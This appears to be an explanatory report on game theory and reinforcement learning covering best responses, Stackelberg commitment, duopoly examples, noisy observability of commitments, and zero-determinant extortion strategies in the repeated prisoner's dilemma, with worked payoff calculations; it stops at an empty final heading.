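# How agents exploit opponents that play best responses

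## What are a best response and a best-response opponent?

In game theory, a best response is a policy that earns a player the most against a given policy of the other player. A best-response opponent plays a best response to whatever policy it faces. Such an opponent is hard to beat in a game like poker, but in games where both sides can gain, another player can exploit the rule it follows. Suppose one person proposes how to split ten coins and a second person accepts or refuses. If the second person refuses, both get nothing. A second person who cares only about coins will accept an offer of one, since refusing leaves them with none. A proposer who knows this offers one coin and keeps nine, even though the second person made no mistake.

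Game theory and reinforcement learning both study this situation. Game theory describes what rational players would end up doing. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and reward, provides procedures an agent could use to arrive at that behavior. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compares the two fields' vocabularies, and most of the definitions below follow it.

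### Games, policies and payoffs

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A policy, which game theorists usually call a strategy, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. When policies involve chance, players compare expected payoffs, which are average payoffs weighted by the probability of each outcome.

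Let u₁(π₁, π₂) be the first player's expected payoff when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. A best response to π₂ is any π₁ that maximizes this payoff. There may be several, but at least one always plays a single action with certainty, because a mixture of two actions earns an average of what each earns alone, which cannot exceed the larger of the two.

This report uses two small games as running examples, with payoffs from Littman and Stone's *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each must yield or go straight. The row player's payoff comes first.

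| Chicken | Column yields | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| Row goes straight | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

The best response to a driver who yields is to go straight, which earns 3.5 instead of 3. The best response to a driver who goes straight is to yield, which earns 1.5 instead of 1. Against a driver who yields exactly half the time, both actions earn 2.25 on average.

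In the prisoner's dilemma each player cooperates or defects.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The exact numbers matter less than their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines the game as one in which the payoff for defecting alone (here 5) exceeds the reward for joint cooperation (3), which exceeds the punishment for joint defection (1), which exceeds the payoff for cooperating alone (0). If Row cooperates half the time and Column a quarter of the time, Row's expected payoff is 0.125 × 3 + 0.375 × 0 + 0.125 × 5 + 0.375 × 1 = 1.375. Row could do better by always defecting, since defecting is the best response to anything Column does in a single round.

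A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is joint defection. Joint cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Chicken has three equilibria: one in which Row yields and Column goes straight, one with the roles swapped, and one in which both choose at random with equal probability. Payoffs differ across these equilibria, and the definition gives no basis for choosing among them.

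A player's security level is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. In chicken this is 1.5, which a driver secures by always yielding. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, which a player secures by always defecting.

Both games are general-sum, meaning that one player's gain need not be the other's loss, as it always is in a zero-sum game. In a two-player zero-sum game, the most that one player can guarantee itself equals the least to which the other can hold it. This amount is called the value of the game. In matching pennies, a standard example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. The value is zero, and each player guarantees it by showing heads and tails with equal probability. General-sum games have no such single value, which causes much of the difficulty with best responses.

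### An opponent that stands still

If the column driver always yields, Row only has to choose between payoffs of 3 and 3.5. Garrido-Merchán proves more generally that when the other players' policies are fixed, the remaining player faces a Markov decision process. This is the standard one-player problem of reinforcement learning, in which each action brings a reward and moves the player to a new state with fixed probabilities. An optimal policy for that problem is exactly a best response, and any ordinary learning algorithm can therefore find one. Q-learning, for example, keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each state and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Against an unchanging opponent, it is guaranteed to reach a best response, provided that its states record enough of what has happened.

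Some larger algorithms grow a pool of policies by repeatedly adding best responses. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes how these algorithms find a best response: they fix the opponents, treat their behaviour as part of the environment and solve the resulting one-player problem.

Even with this reduction, a best response can be hard to find. If the opponent's actions depend on the history of play, the learner has to track the same information as the opponent, some of which it may be unable to see. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) proves that learning a best response to such an opponent can be computationally hard even in a game with two states and two actions per player, because a fast general method for doing so would also solve learning parity with noise, a problem long presumed intractable. A perfect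 best-response opponent is therefore an idealisation outside small games, and experimenters use approximations.

The more important limit is that the reduction requires the opponent's policy to stay fixed. Littman and Stone describe a best-response agent as one that maximises its own payoff on the assumption that its behaviour has no effect on its opponent. In chicken, this agent goes straight against drivers who yield and yields to drivers who go straight. No policy does better against a driver whose policy is fixed. But if the other driver works out this rule before choosing a policy, that driver goes straight. The responder then yields and gets 1.5, whereas both drivers would have got 3 if both had yielded.

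A driver known to go straight no matter what would have done better, earning 3.5, because the other driver's best response would then have been to yield and earn 1.5. Yet in the one-player problem, going straight at someone who is also going straight is an error, since it earns 1 and yielding earns 1.5. That problem takes the opponent's policy as given, but here the opponent chose the policy because of how the responder replies. A rule that gives the optimal answer to every fixed policy can therefore still be a bad rule to be known for following. For the same reason, it can help to fix one's policy first.

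### Two ways of training with a best response

The phrase "training against a best response" invites confusion between two different experiments.

In one of them, an agent learns a best response to a fixed policy. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used this to test Solly, a neural network that learned Liar's Poker by playing copies of itself. (Liar's Poker is a bluffing game in which players bid on how often a digit occurs across everyone's hidden hands.) The researchers froze Solly at various stages of its training, so that it could not adapt, and trained separate networks to win as much as possible from each frozen version. In the three-player game, these networks won about 1 unit per round against a version trained for 10,000 steps and about 0.25 against versions trained for much longer. Winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round.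 The figures are lower bounds, since a better-trained challenger might have won more.

In the other experiment, an agent trains against an opponent that best-responds to it. The agent in training is now the leader, the player whose policy comes first, and the opponent is the responder ("follower" in much of the literature). Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Shaping*, write the task as one optimisation problem inside another. Let θ₁ stand for the leader's parameters (the weights of its network, say) and θ₂ for the responder's, and let R₁ and R₂ be their expected returns, the payoffs added up over a whole game. With b(θ₁) for the responder's best reply to the leader, the two problems are:

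> Responder: b(θ₁) = the θ₂ that maximises R₂(θ₁, θ₂)
>
> Leader: choose the θ₁ that maximises R₁(θ₁, b(θ₁))

The leader's parameters appear twice in its objective because changing them affects its return both directly and through the responder's behavior. Against a frozen opponent, only the direct effect exists. Readers can therefore tell which experiment a paper describes by checking whether the opponent would behave differently if the learner had a different policy.

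An agent can learn opposite behavior against a fixed opponent and against a best-response opponent. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated over many rounds, an agent trained against a frozen policy that always cooperates learns to defect and earns 5 a round. If the same agent leads a best responder, constant defection earns it only 1 a round, because the responder defects too. It can do better with tit-for-tat, the policy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. *Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2022) gives tit-for-tat as an example of a policy that leads a responder to cooperate. Over a long game against tit-for-tat, the responder averages close to 1 a round by always defecting, 2.5 by alternating between the two actions, and 3 by always cooperating. The best responder therefore cooperates, and the leader also earns 3. A leader can earn more than this with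 other policies, but the example shows that the nested objective is not inherently predatory and that what the leader learns depends on the game.

In practice, researchers usually run the nested problem as two loops. The leader makes one adjustment, the responder trains against the new leader until it stops improving, and the cycle repeats. Gerstgrasser and Parkes state that this solves the nested problem only if the responder reaches a best response to each leader policy and the leader is scored only on play against that best response. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) uses two loops but doesn't meet the second condition. In simple matrix games, a simulated participant took 50 learning steps against a fixed leader, and the leader was then adjusted according to its total return over all 50. Part of the leader's score therefore came from play against an opponent that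 was still learning, so its final policy may suit the learning process rather than the behaviour the opponent eventually learns. In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its behaviour for its effect on what the other player learns, and the opponent often takes only one or a few steps between the leader's updates. These problems are related, but a leader that does well in one may not do well in another.

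### Two senses of "exploited"

The word "exploit" covers two kinds of loss. In research on poker and other two-player zero-sum games, a player is exploited when somebody finds its mistakes and plays to punish them. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines a player's exploitability as the amount a best-responding adversary wins beyond its value of the game. Suppose the player who wants a match in matching pennies shows heads 70% of the time. With a stake of 1 per round, an adversary who always shows tails wins 70% of rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.4 per round. The value of the game is zero, so the player's exploitability is 0.4. An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero, but a best response often does not, and *StratFormer* (2026) warns that it can become highly exploitable when the assumption about the opponent is wrong. For example, a matcher who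 notices that the adversary always shows tails can win every round by showing tails too.

The driver who yields and collects 1.5 is exploited in a different way. No policy would have earned that driver more against a car that was going straight. The driver loses out because the other driver chose a policy in anticipation of that reply. Aghajohari and colleagues describe trained agents that "exploit opponent's rationality" in this sense, and the same kind of exploitation is at issue whenever an agent trains as a leader against a best responder. It also occurs with opponents that adapt during play. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that a new agent, trained against an opponent that works out a best response within each game, forced that opponent to cooperate on unfair terms.

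An exact best responder cannot earn less than its security level, because it can always choose the policy that guarantees that payoff. A leader can therefore push it down to 1.5 in chicken, or to an average of 1 a round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but no lower. What remains to be divided is the gains above that level, and a responder that accepts any improvement, however small, leaves nearly all of them to the leader. In a two-player zero-sum game there are no such gains to divide, because the responder's security level equals the value of the game to it, and a leader whose policy is known must concede at least that much. A best responder is therefore much less exposed to exploitation in poker than in a negotiation.

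## Why can committing first beat a player who always replies optimally?

A leader facing a best responder in effect chooses both players' policies. It can predict the reply b(x) to each policy x it might adopt, then commit to the x that gives it the highest payoff once the responder has replied. The responder can only choose a reply to an x that is already fixed. The leader's predictions would be less reliable if the responder sometimes replied out of spite or by mistake, so the responder's optimal play also helps the leader.

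Economists call this Stackelberg commitment, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it in 1934 for firms deciding how much to produce. Committing first does not help in every game. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the responder defects whatever the leader commits to, so the leader's best option is also to defect. A leader can beat its equilibrium payoff only if its policy changes the responder's best reply in the leader's favor.

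### The U/D game

*Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) illustrates the idea with a small game common in this literature. The leader picks U or D, and the responder picks L or R. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| U/D game | Responder plays L | Responder plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose first that both players choose at the same time. U earns the leader more than D in either column, so the leader plays U. The responder can foresee this and plays L, its best reply to U. Each player gets 1, and (U, L) is the only equilibrium.

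If the leader commits to D before the responder moves, the responder's best reply is R, which earns it 1 instead of 0, and the leader gets 2. In each column, D gives the leader one point less than U, but committing to D moves the responder to column R, where the leader's payoffs are two points higher. The responder is no worse off, since it also earned 1 at the equilibrium.

The leader can do better by randomising. If it plays U with probability p, the responder earns p from L and 1 − p from R, so R remains a best reply as long as p is at most one half. The leader earns 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p when the responder plays R, so it wants the largest p at which the responder still does so.

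| Leader's policy | Best reply | Leader earns | Responder earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always U | L | 1 | 1 |
| Always D | R | 2 | 1 |
| U 49%, D 51% | R | 2.49 | 0.51 |
| U 50%, D 50% | R (tied with L) | 2.5 | 0.5 |

At the even mix, the responder is indifferent between its two actions. Conitzer and Korzhyk follow the usual convention that it then picks the one the leader prefers. Without that convention, the game would have no best commitment, because the leader could always do slightly better by moving closer to the even mix. The convention matters little here, since a leader worried about the tie can play U 49.9% of the time and lose only a thousandth of a point.

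The leader's even mix holds the responder to 0.5, its security level, which it could guarantee by tossing a fair coin between L and R. The leader plays D just often enough to make R worth choosing. Playing D more often would raise the responder's payoff without benefiting the leader.

This works only if the responder knows the leader's probabilities but not the action drawn from them. If the responder saw the action before moving, it would play L after U and R after D. The even mix would then earn the leader an average of 1.5, less than it gets by committing to D.

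### Finding the best commitment

In larger games the same search needs an algorithm. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published one in 2006, and Conitzer and Korzhyk set it out in their later paper. It starts by guessing the reply. Fix one responder action j, and consider only those leader policies to which j is a best reply. Among them, find the policy that pays the leader most. With xᵢ for the probability of the leader's action i, the problem is:

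> Maximise Σᵢ xᵢ u₁(i, j)
>
> subject to Σᵢ xᵢ u₂(i, j) ≥ Σᵢ xᵢ u₂(i, k) for every other reply k,
>
> with every xᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ xᵢ = 1

The objective and constraints are linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The algorithm solves one such program for each responder action. Some programs have no solution, because no leader policy makes the corresponding action a best reply. The best commitment is the solution to the program with the highest value.

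The U/D game needs two programs, one for each of the follower's replies. For L, the leader maximises p subject to p ≥ 1 − p, which gives p = 1 and a value of 1. For R, the leader maximises 2 + p subject to 1 − p ≥ p, which gives p = ½ and a value of 2.5. The leader chooses the second solution because its value is higher.

In chicken, by contrast, commitment only lets the leader select its favourite of the game's three equilibria. Let p be the probability that the leader yields. The responder's best reply is to yield as long as p is at most one half, and the leader then earns 3.5 − 0.5p, which is highest at p = 0. If the leader yields more than half the time, the responder goes straight and the leader earns at most 1.5. The leader's best commitment is therefore to go straight every time, which earns 3.5, the same as in its favourite equilibrium.

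Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, prove that this pattern holds in finite two-player games that are non-degenerate, meaning that no policy mixing k actions has more than k single-action best replies. In such a game, if the best commitment is to a single action, then that action and the reply to it form a Nash equilibrium. To get more than it would in any Nash equilibrium, a leader therefore has to randomise, as in the U/D game.

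Randomised commitments of this kind are used in security. Conitzer and Korzhyk mention the placement of checkpoints and canine units at Los Angeles International Airport and the assignment of US air marshals to flights. In these cases the defender is the leader and must choose a pattern of patrols that an attacker may study before choosing a target.

### A guarantee for the leader

*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that in finite two-player games, a leader that can commit to a mixed policy gets payoffs at least as high as its payoffs in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game.

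If the leader commits to its strategy from any Nash equilibrium, the responder's equilibrium strategy is a best reply. If that strategy mixes several actions, each must be a best reply on its own, or the responder would drop it. The leader's equilibrium payoff is an average over those actions, so at least one of them gives the leader that much or more. If the responder picks that action, the leader gets at least its equilibrium payoff, and its best commitment does at least as well.

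The leader's advantage can depend on how the responder breaks ties, and the responder has no reason of its own to break them in the leader's favor. In most games, the leader can solve this by shifting its probabilities slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly best. In some games, it can't. For example, if the responder gets 1 whatever happens, while the leader gets 2 when the responder plays L and 0 when it plays R, then the leader gets 2 in one equilibrium. But no commitment can guarantee that payoff, because the responder is always indifferent between L and R.

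Von Stengel and Zamir describe the leader's possible payoffs in such cases as a range. In an earlier report, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), they showed that this range is an interval, which shrinks to a point in generic games, those without coincidental ties in the payoffs. As Leonardos and Melolidakis explain, the bottom of the interval is what the leader can guarantee however the responder breaks ties, and no Nash equilibrium gives the leader more than the top. In generic games, the leader can therefore guarantee at least as much as it would get in any Nash equilibrium, but in other games this can depend on the responder breaking ties in the leader's favor.

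The theorem also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately recommends one to each player, and neither can gain by disobeying. Conitzer and Korzhyk found an easy proof of this part by merging the separate linear programs into one. The merged program is the standard one for correlated equilibria, minus the constraints that ensure the leader gains nothing by disobeying, which are unnecessary because a committed leader cannot disobey. Removing constraints from a maximisation can never lower the maximum, so the leader does at least as well as in its best correlated equilibrium.

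Most of von Stengel and Zamir's conclusions fail with three or more players, because the remaining players then have their own game to play after the leader moves. A leader that can commit only to a single action can also do much worse than at equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, a leader that commits to heads loses every round.

### Why the gain vanishes in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the responder's best reply b(x) to any policy x is also the worst reply for the leader. The leader therefore does best by committing to the policy with the highest worst-case payoff. That payoff, the leader's security level, equals the value of the game, which the leader also earns in any Nash equilibrium, so commitment adds nothing. In matching pennies, for example, the leader averages zero with or without commitment.

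John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, used leader-follower games to define good play in zero-sum games. Leonardos and Melolidakis recount that the two men imagined one player choosing a mixed policy first and the other replying with full knowledge of it, since the "best way of playing" then has a clear meaning. They then reversed the order, which gives the same answer in zero-sum games but generally not in others.

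A little common interest can be enough to break the equality. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that the equality holds in "weakly unilaterally competitive" games, where, roughly, a player who gains by changing its own action never helps the other by doing so. It fails in several other families of games that theorists had proposed as generalisations of the zero-sum case. In the U/D game, the leader's advantage comes entirely from the fact that both players prefer R to L when the leader plays D.

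### Two firms in one market

Von Stackelberg's own example had two firms that sell the same product and choose how much to make. Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, give a version with convenient numbers. The price is 109 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 1 to make. A firm that makes q₁ while its rival makes q₂ earns:

> (108 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁

A firm's best response to a rival's output q₂ is to produce (108 − q₂)/2, so it produces less when its rival produces more. If both firms choose at once, the only equilibrium, called the Cournot equilibrium, has each producing 36 units and earning a profit of 1,296.

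A leader can substitute the rival's best reply into its own profit formula. If the leader makes q₁ units, the rival makes (108 − q₁)/2, so the leader earns q₁(108 − q₁)/2. This profit is highest at q₁ = 54, where the leader earns 1,458. The rival then makes 27 units and earns 729.

| Outcome | Quantities | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Cournot equilibrium | 36, 36 | 1,296, 1,296 |
| One firm leads | 54, 27 | 1,458, 729 |
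| Both firms collude | 27, 27 | 1,458, 1,458 |

The leader in this market commits to one quantity and does not randomise. Because quantities vary almost continuously, the leader can fine-tune its commitment by changing the amount, whereas the U/D leader could adjust only its probabilities.

Commitment can hurt the responder whether it lowers or raises the players' joint payoff. A firm that leads earns exactly what it would have earned from collusion, and its rival earns half as much. Compared with the equilibrium, the leader gains 162 and the responder loses 567, so the firms' joint profit falls. In the U/D game, commitment raised the joint payoff from 2 to 3, but the responder still ended up with less than at equilibrium.

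### When the responder gains

Suppose instead that the two firms sell different products and compete on price. Each sells 84 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price) units, at no cost. The best response to a rival's price p is (84 + p)/4, so a firm charges more when its rival charges more. At the simultaneous equilibrium, both charge 28 and earn 1,568. If one firm commits first, it does best to charge 30, and the responder charges 28.50. The leader then earns 1,575 and the responder earns 1,624.50. Both earn more than at the simultaneous equilibrium, but the responder gains more because it can slightly undercut a rival that has fixed a high price.

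Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, shows that the responder in such games earns either more than the leader or less than it would have earned in simultaneous play. The result requires a symmetric game with a single symmetric equilibrium, where a best-responding player's payoff moves in only one direction as the other player's choice increases.

The reasoning can be reconstructed using V(z), the most that a player can earn when the other chooses z. The first case is that V rises with z, as it does with prices. When the leader chooses x, the responder replies with b(x) and earns V(x). The leader faces b(x), so it earns at most V(b(x)). If x is above the equilibrium level, b(x) is below x, because the best-response curve crosses the line of equal choices only once. The responder then earns at least as much as the leader. If x is below the equilibrium level,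 the responder earns less than at equilibrium. When V falls with z, as it does with quantities, the same argument holds with the directions reversed.

Whether the responder gains or loses depends on which way the leader has to move to get a better reply. A quantity leader raises its output to make its rival cut back, and the extra output hurts the rival. A price leader raises its price so that its rival will do the same, and the rival benefits from the leader's higher price. The 2003 version of von Stengel's paper concludes that in games of this kind, the players either both want to go first or both want to go second.

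A responder can also earn as much as the leader. In the traveller's dilemma, two people each claim an amount for lost luggage. The airline pays both of them the lower claim, plus a small bonus for whoever made it and minus a small penalty for the other. Each wants to undercut the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim the minimum. Leonardos and Melolidakis calculate that the best commitment leads to an outcome close to the best available to the pair, and that both players earn the same amount.

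### Making the commitment stick

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a useful commitment must be irreversible and that the other player must reliably learn of it. Both conditions matter in the games above. In the U/D game, once the responder has chosen R, a leader committed to D would earn 3 instead of 2 by switching to U. A firm that has promised to make 54 units, and sees its rival make 27, would earn about 1,640 instead of 1,458 by making 40.5. If the responder expects the leader to switch, it will not give the reply the leader wanted, and both players will return to the equilibrium.

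In Chicken, the leader has no reason to back out of going straight, because that is already the best response to a driver who yields. It only needs the other driver to believe that it will go straight. A leader needs a way to bind itself when it commits to an outcome that is not an equilibrium, which is also when commitment is most valuable.

When researchers train a leader in two loops, the training procedure commits the leader to its policy, and the responder learns about that policy by playing against it. In other settings, researchers have to explain why the leader can't change its policy.

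Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight chance of the responder misperceiving the leader's action eliminates the advantage of moving first. His example gives both players the same incentives as the U/D game. In the payoffs listed by Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, the leader always gets 3 more than in the U/D game, and the responder gains or loses the same amounts as in that game by switching its reply.

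Suppose the leader picks one action, and the responder sees a signal of it that is wrong 1% of the time. The leader cannot play D for certain in equilibrium, because the responder would know this in advance, treat any signal of U as an error, and always play R. The leader could then switch to U and collect 3. The only equilibrium without randomising is therefore the old one, in which the leader plays U and the responder plays L whatever the signal. The same argument holds with an error rate of one in a million.

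Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed equilibria, one of which stays close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. Huck and Müller give formulas for this equilibrium in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998), and they carry over to the U/D game. With an error rate of ε, the leader plays D with probability 1 − ε. The responder always plays R after a signal of D, and plays R with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε) after a signal of U. Because the leader now plays U occasionally, a signal of U is equally likely to be true or false, so the responder has a reason to pay attention to the signal. The leader earns about 1.99 when ε is 1% and about 1.88 when it is 10%, compared with 2 under perfect observation. Turocy's calculations show that this equilibrium exists as long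 as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time.

Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the reply to larger games, showing that in generic ones at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation approximately survives small noise. The dispute is then about which equilibrium players would reach. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage*, examined Bagwell's example under many models of learning and evolution, and their results favour Bagwell. According to their earlier draft, *Loss of Commitment*, only one of the processes, a continuous drift towards best responses, always led to the Stackelberg outcome under noise, and all the others could end at the equilibrium with no first-mover advantage.

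People behaved otherwise when Huck and Müller had students in Berlin play a version of the game for money, with the same incentives as the U/D game in different units. Leaders wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope, and a numbered chip drawn from an urn decided whether the signal on the outside was true. With 1% noise, 13 of 20 leaders chose the equivalent of D in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a further session of ten rounds with 11 leaders, it rose from 3 to 9. Bagwell's equilibrium requires responders to ignore the signal, but responders in the noisy games saw a signal of commitment 212 times and best-responded to it all but 16 times. Leaders learned to rely on responders taking the signal at face value.

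The groups were small and each player had only two actions, and Huck and Müller acknowledge that with more actions, play might settle between the two outcomes. Their explanation is still persuasive. Bagwell's argument depends on a responder sophisticated enough to distrust what it observes, and a responder that simply replies to what it observes is easier to lead.

*The Fragility of Commitment* reaches a similar conclusion about responders that must incur a cost to observe the leader's action. In standard models of quantity and price competition, even a small cost makes equilibrium payoffs the same as if the responder could not observe the action at all. A responder that is sure what the leader will do has no reason to look, and if the responder won't look, the leader has no reason to keep its commitment. Here too, commitment regains its value when the model allows for imperfectly rational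 players. In the U/D game, commitment can keep its value even when both players are fully rational. If looking costs a small amount c, there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays D with probability 1 − c, the responder looks half the time and otherwise plays R, and the leader still earns 2.

A mixed commitment is harder to observe than a single action, because the responder has to estimate its probabilities from past play. Suppose a leader choosing between U and D plays each with probability 1/2, and the responder sees an odd number of earlier rounds and replies to whichever action was more common. Half the time that action is U, and the responder plays L. Overall, the leader averages 1.5, less than the 2 it would get from always playing D. A longer record does not help, because both replies are equally good for the responder against an even mix. A leader that plays U only 40% of the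 time has a margin for error. After 101 observed rounds it averages about 2.36, close to the 2.4 it would get if the responder knew the mix. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies this problem in general and finds games in which the best commitment against a responder who knows the mix is far from optimal when the responder has only a limited record. In another of its examples, limited observation can only help the leader.

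## How does an extortion strategy profit from an optimal reply?

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a leader gains nothing by committing. If the game repeats, the leader can commit to a rule for reacting to the responder's earlier moves, and some rules, such as tit-for-tat, make cooperation the responder's best reply. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that equally simple rules, which they called extortionate, can make cooperation the best reply while giving the leader most of the gains.

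### Four probabilities

A memory-one policy depends only on the previous round, which had one of four outcomes. Four numbers therefore describe the policy: the leader's probabilities of cooperating after both players cooperated (p₁), after only the responder defected (p₂), after only the leader defected (p₃) and after both defected (p₄). Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) and constant defection is (0, 0, 0, 0). The policy also needs a rule for the first move, but this usually doesn't affect the long-run average.

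Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory gives the responder no advantage over such a leader when the same game repeats indefinitely. Whatever policy the responder uses, some memory-one policy would have given both players the same scores.

### Forcing a relation between the scores

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a short proof of the central result. It follows the leader's probability of cooperating from one round to the next. If both players have just cooperated, the leader cooperated for certain in that round and will do so again with probability p₁, a change of p₁ − 1. After the other three outcomes the changes are p₂ − 1, p₃ and p₄. Suppose the leader picks its four probabilities so that, after every outcome, the change equals

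> α × (leader's payoff) + β × (responder's payoff) + γ

for some constants α, β and γ. Over a whole game, the changes add up to the leader's final probability of cooperating minus its initial one. That total lies between −1 and 1 however long the game lasts, so the average change per round shrinks to zero. With s₁ and s₂ for the two players' average payoffs, it follows that

> α s₁ + β s₂ + γ = 0

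The proof holds for any policy the responder uses, even one that changes every round. Press and Dyson derived the same equation by writing the scores as determinants in which one column depends only on the leader's policy. The leader can choose its policy to make a determinant zero, so they called such policies zero-determinant strategies.

A leader cannot enforce every such equation, because its four numbers have to be probabilities. For example, it cannot fix its own score. It can fix the responder's score at any level from 1 to 3, but this is a poor way to exploit a best responder, because every policy is then a best reply. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) studies the policy (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which gives any opponent a score of exactly 2. Against an opponent that always defects, a leader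 using this policy scores only 0.75. To profit from the responder's optimisation, the leader has to tie the two scores together so that the responder can raise its own only by raising the leader's.

### Three points for the leader, one for the responder

Mutual defection gives each player 1, which is also the security level. An extortionate policy makes the leader's surplus over that level a fixed multiple χ of the responder's:

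> s₁ − 1 = χ (s₂ − 1), with χ greater than 1

Press and Dyson work out the case χ = 3. For each outcome of the previous round, take the leader's surplus minus three times the responder's, and divide by 26 to get the change in the leader's probability of cooperating. (The leader could use any larger number, or one as small as 13. The choice affects how sharply it reacts, but not the equation it enforces.)

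| Previous round | Leader's surplus − 3 × responder's | Change | Leader cooperates with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | −4/26 | 11/13 |
| Only the responder defected | −1 − 12 = −13 | −13/26 | 1/2 |
| Only the leader defected | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The leader becomes less likely to cooperate when the responder is ahead of the agreed ratio, and more likely when the responder is behind. If the responder always cooperates, the leader cooperates on average in 7 of every 11 rounds and defects in the other 4. The leader averages 41/11 per round, or about 3.73, and the responder 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of three to one.

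The responder does best by always cooperating, even in rounds when the leader defects. Suppose it defects once and then returns to cooperating. In a round when the leader cooperates, defecting earns the responder 5 points instead of 3, but it lowers the leader's probability of cooperating in the next round from 11/13 to 1/2. Part of that drop carries over into later rounds, so the responder loses 2.45 points in total to gain 2. In a round when the leader defects, the responder gains 1 point by defecting too but loses 1.91 points later.

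This policy would not form a Nash equilibrium with a responder that always cooperates, since the leader could earn 5 a round by always defecting. As in the U/D game, the leader profits only if it is bound to its policy or the responder believes it is.

The responder also can't escape extortion by preventing average payoffs from converging, for instance by alternating stretches of cooperation and defection, each three times as long as the last. Earlier proofs for infinitely repeated games assumed convergence. In *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, Ueda (2026) removes this assumption and shows that the total expected deviation from the enforced equation stays under a fixed bound. For the policy in the table, the leader's total expected surplus stays within 26 points of three times the responder's, however many rounds are played.

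### Why greed has a limit

When the responder cooperates fully under the payoffs used here, the leader scores (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and the responder scores (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ).

| χ | Leader's score | Responder's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 4.31 | 1.03 |

Tit-for-tat is the case χ = 1, and it enforces equal scores by the same mechanism. As Press and Dyson remark, one might have assumed before 2012 that any policy linking the two scores had to be fair in this way.

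As χ grows, the leader's score approaches 13/3, or about 4.33, and the responder's approaches 1. The responder can get 1 by always defecting, so at the limit it no longer has a reason to cooperate. No commitment could get the leader more than 13/3 against an exact best responder, because the responder never accepts less than 1, and 13/3 is the most the leader can average when the responder averages 1. By raising χ, the leader can therefore get as close as it likes to the best score any commitment could achieve. As with the near-even mix in the U/D game, the leader must leave the responder slightly better off than if it refused.

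An exact best responder will cooperate for a surplus of 0.03, but a responder that has to discover the benefit by trial may not notice such a small reward. If it has always defected so far, it has to cooperate first, because the extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection. With χ = 3, the responder loses 1 point by cooperating once, but this leads to an average of 7/13 rounds in which the extortioner cooperates and the responder defects. Each such round gives the responder 4 points more than mutual defection, so its net gain is about 1.15 points. In general, the net gain is 15/(4χ + 1), which falls to 0.71 at χ = 5 and to 0.04 at χ = 100.

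### A responder that climbs its own gradient

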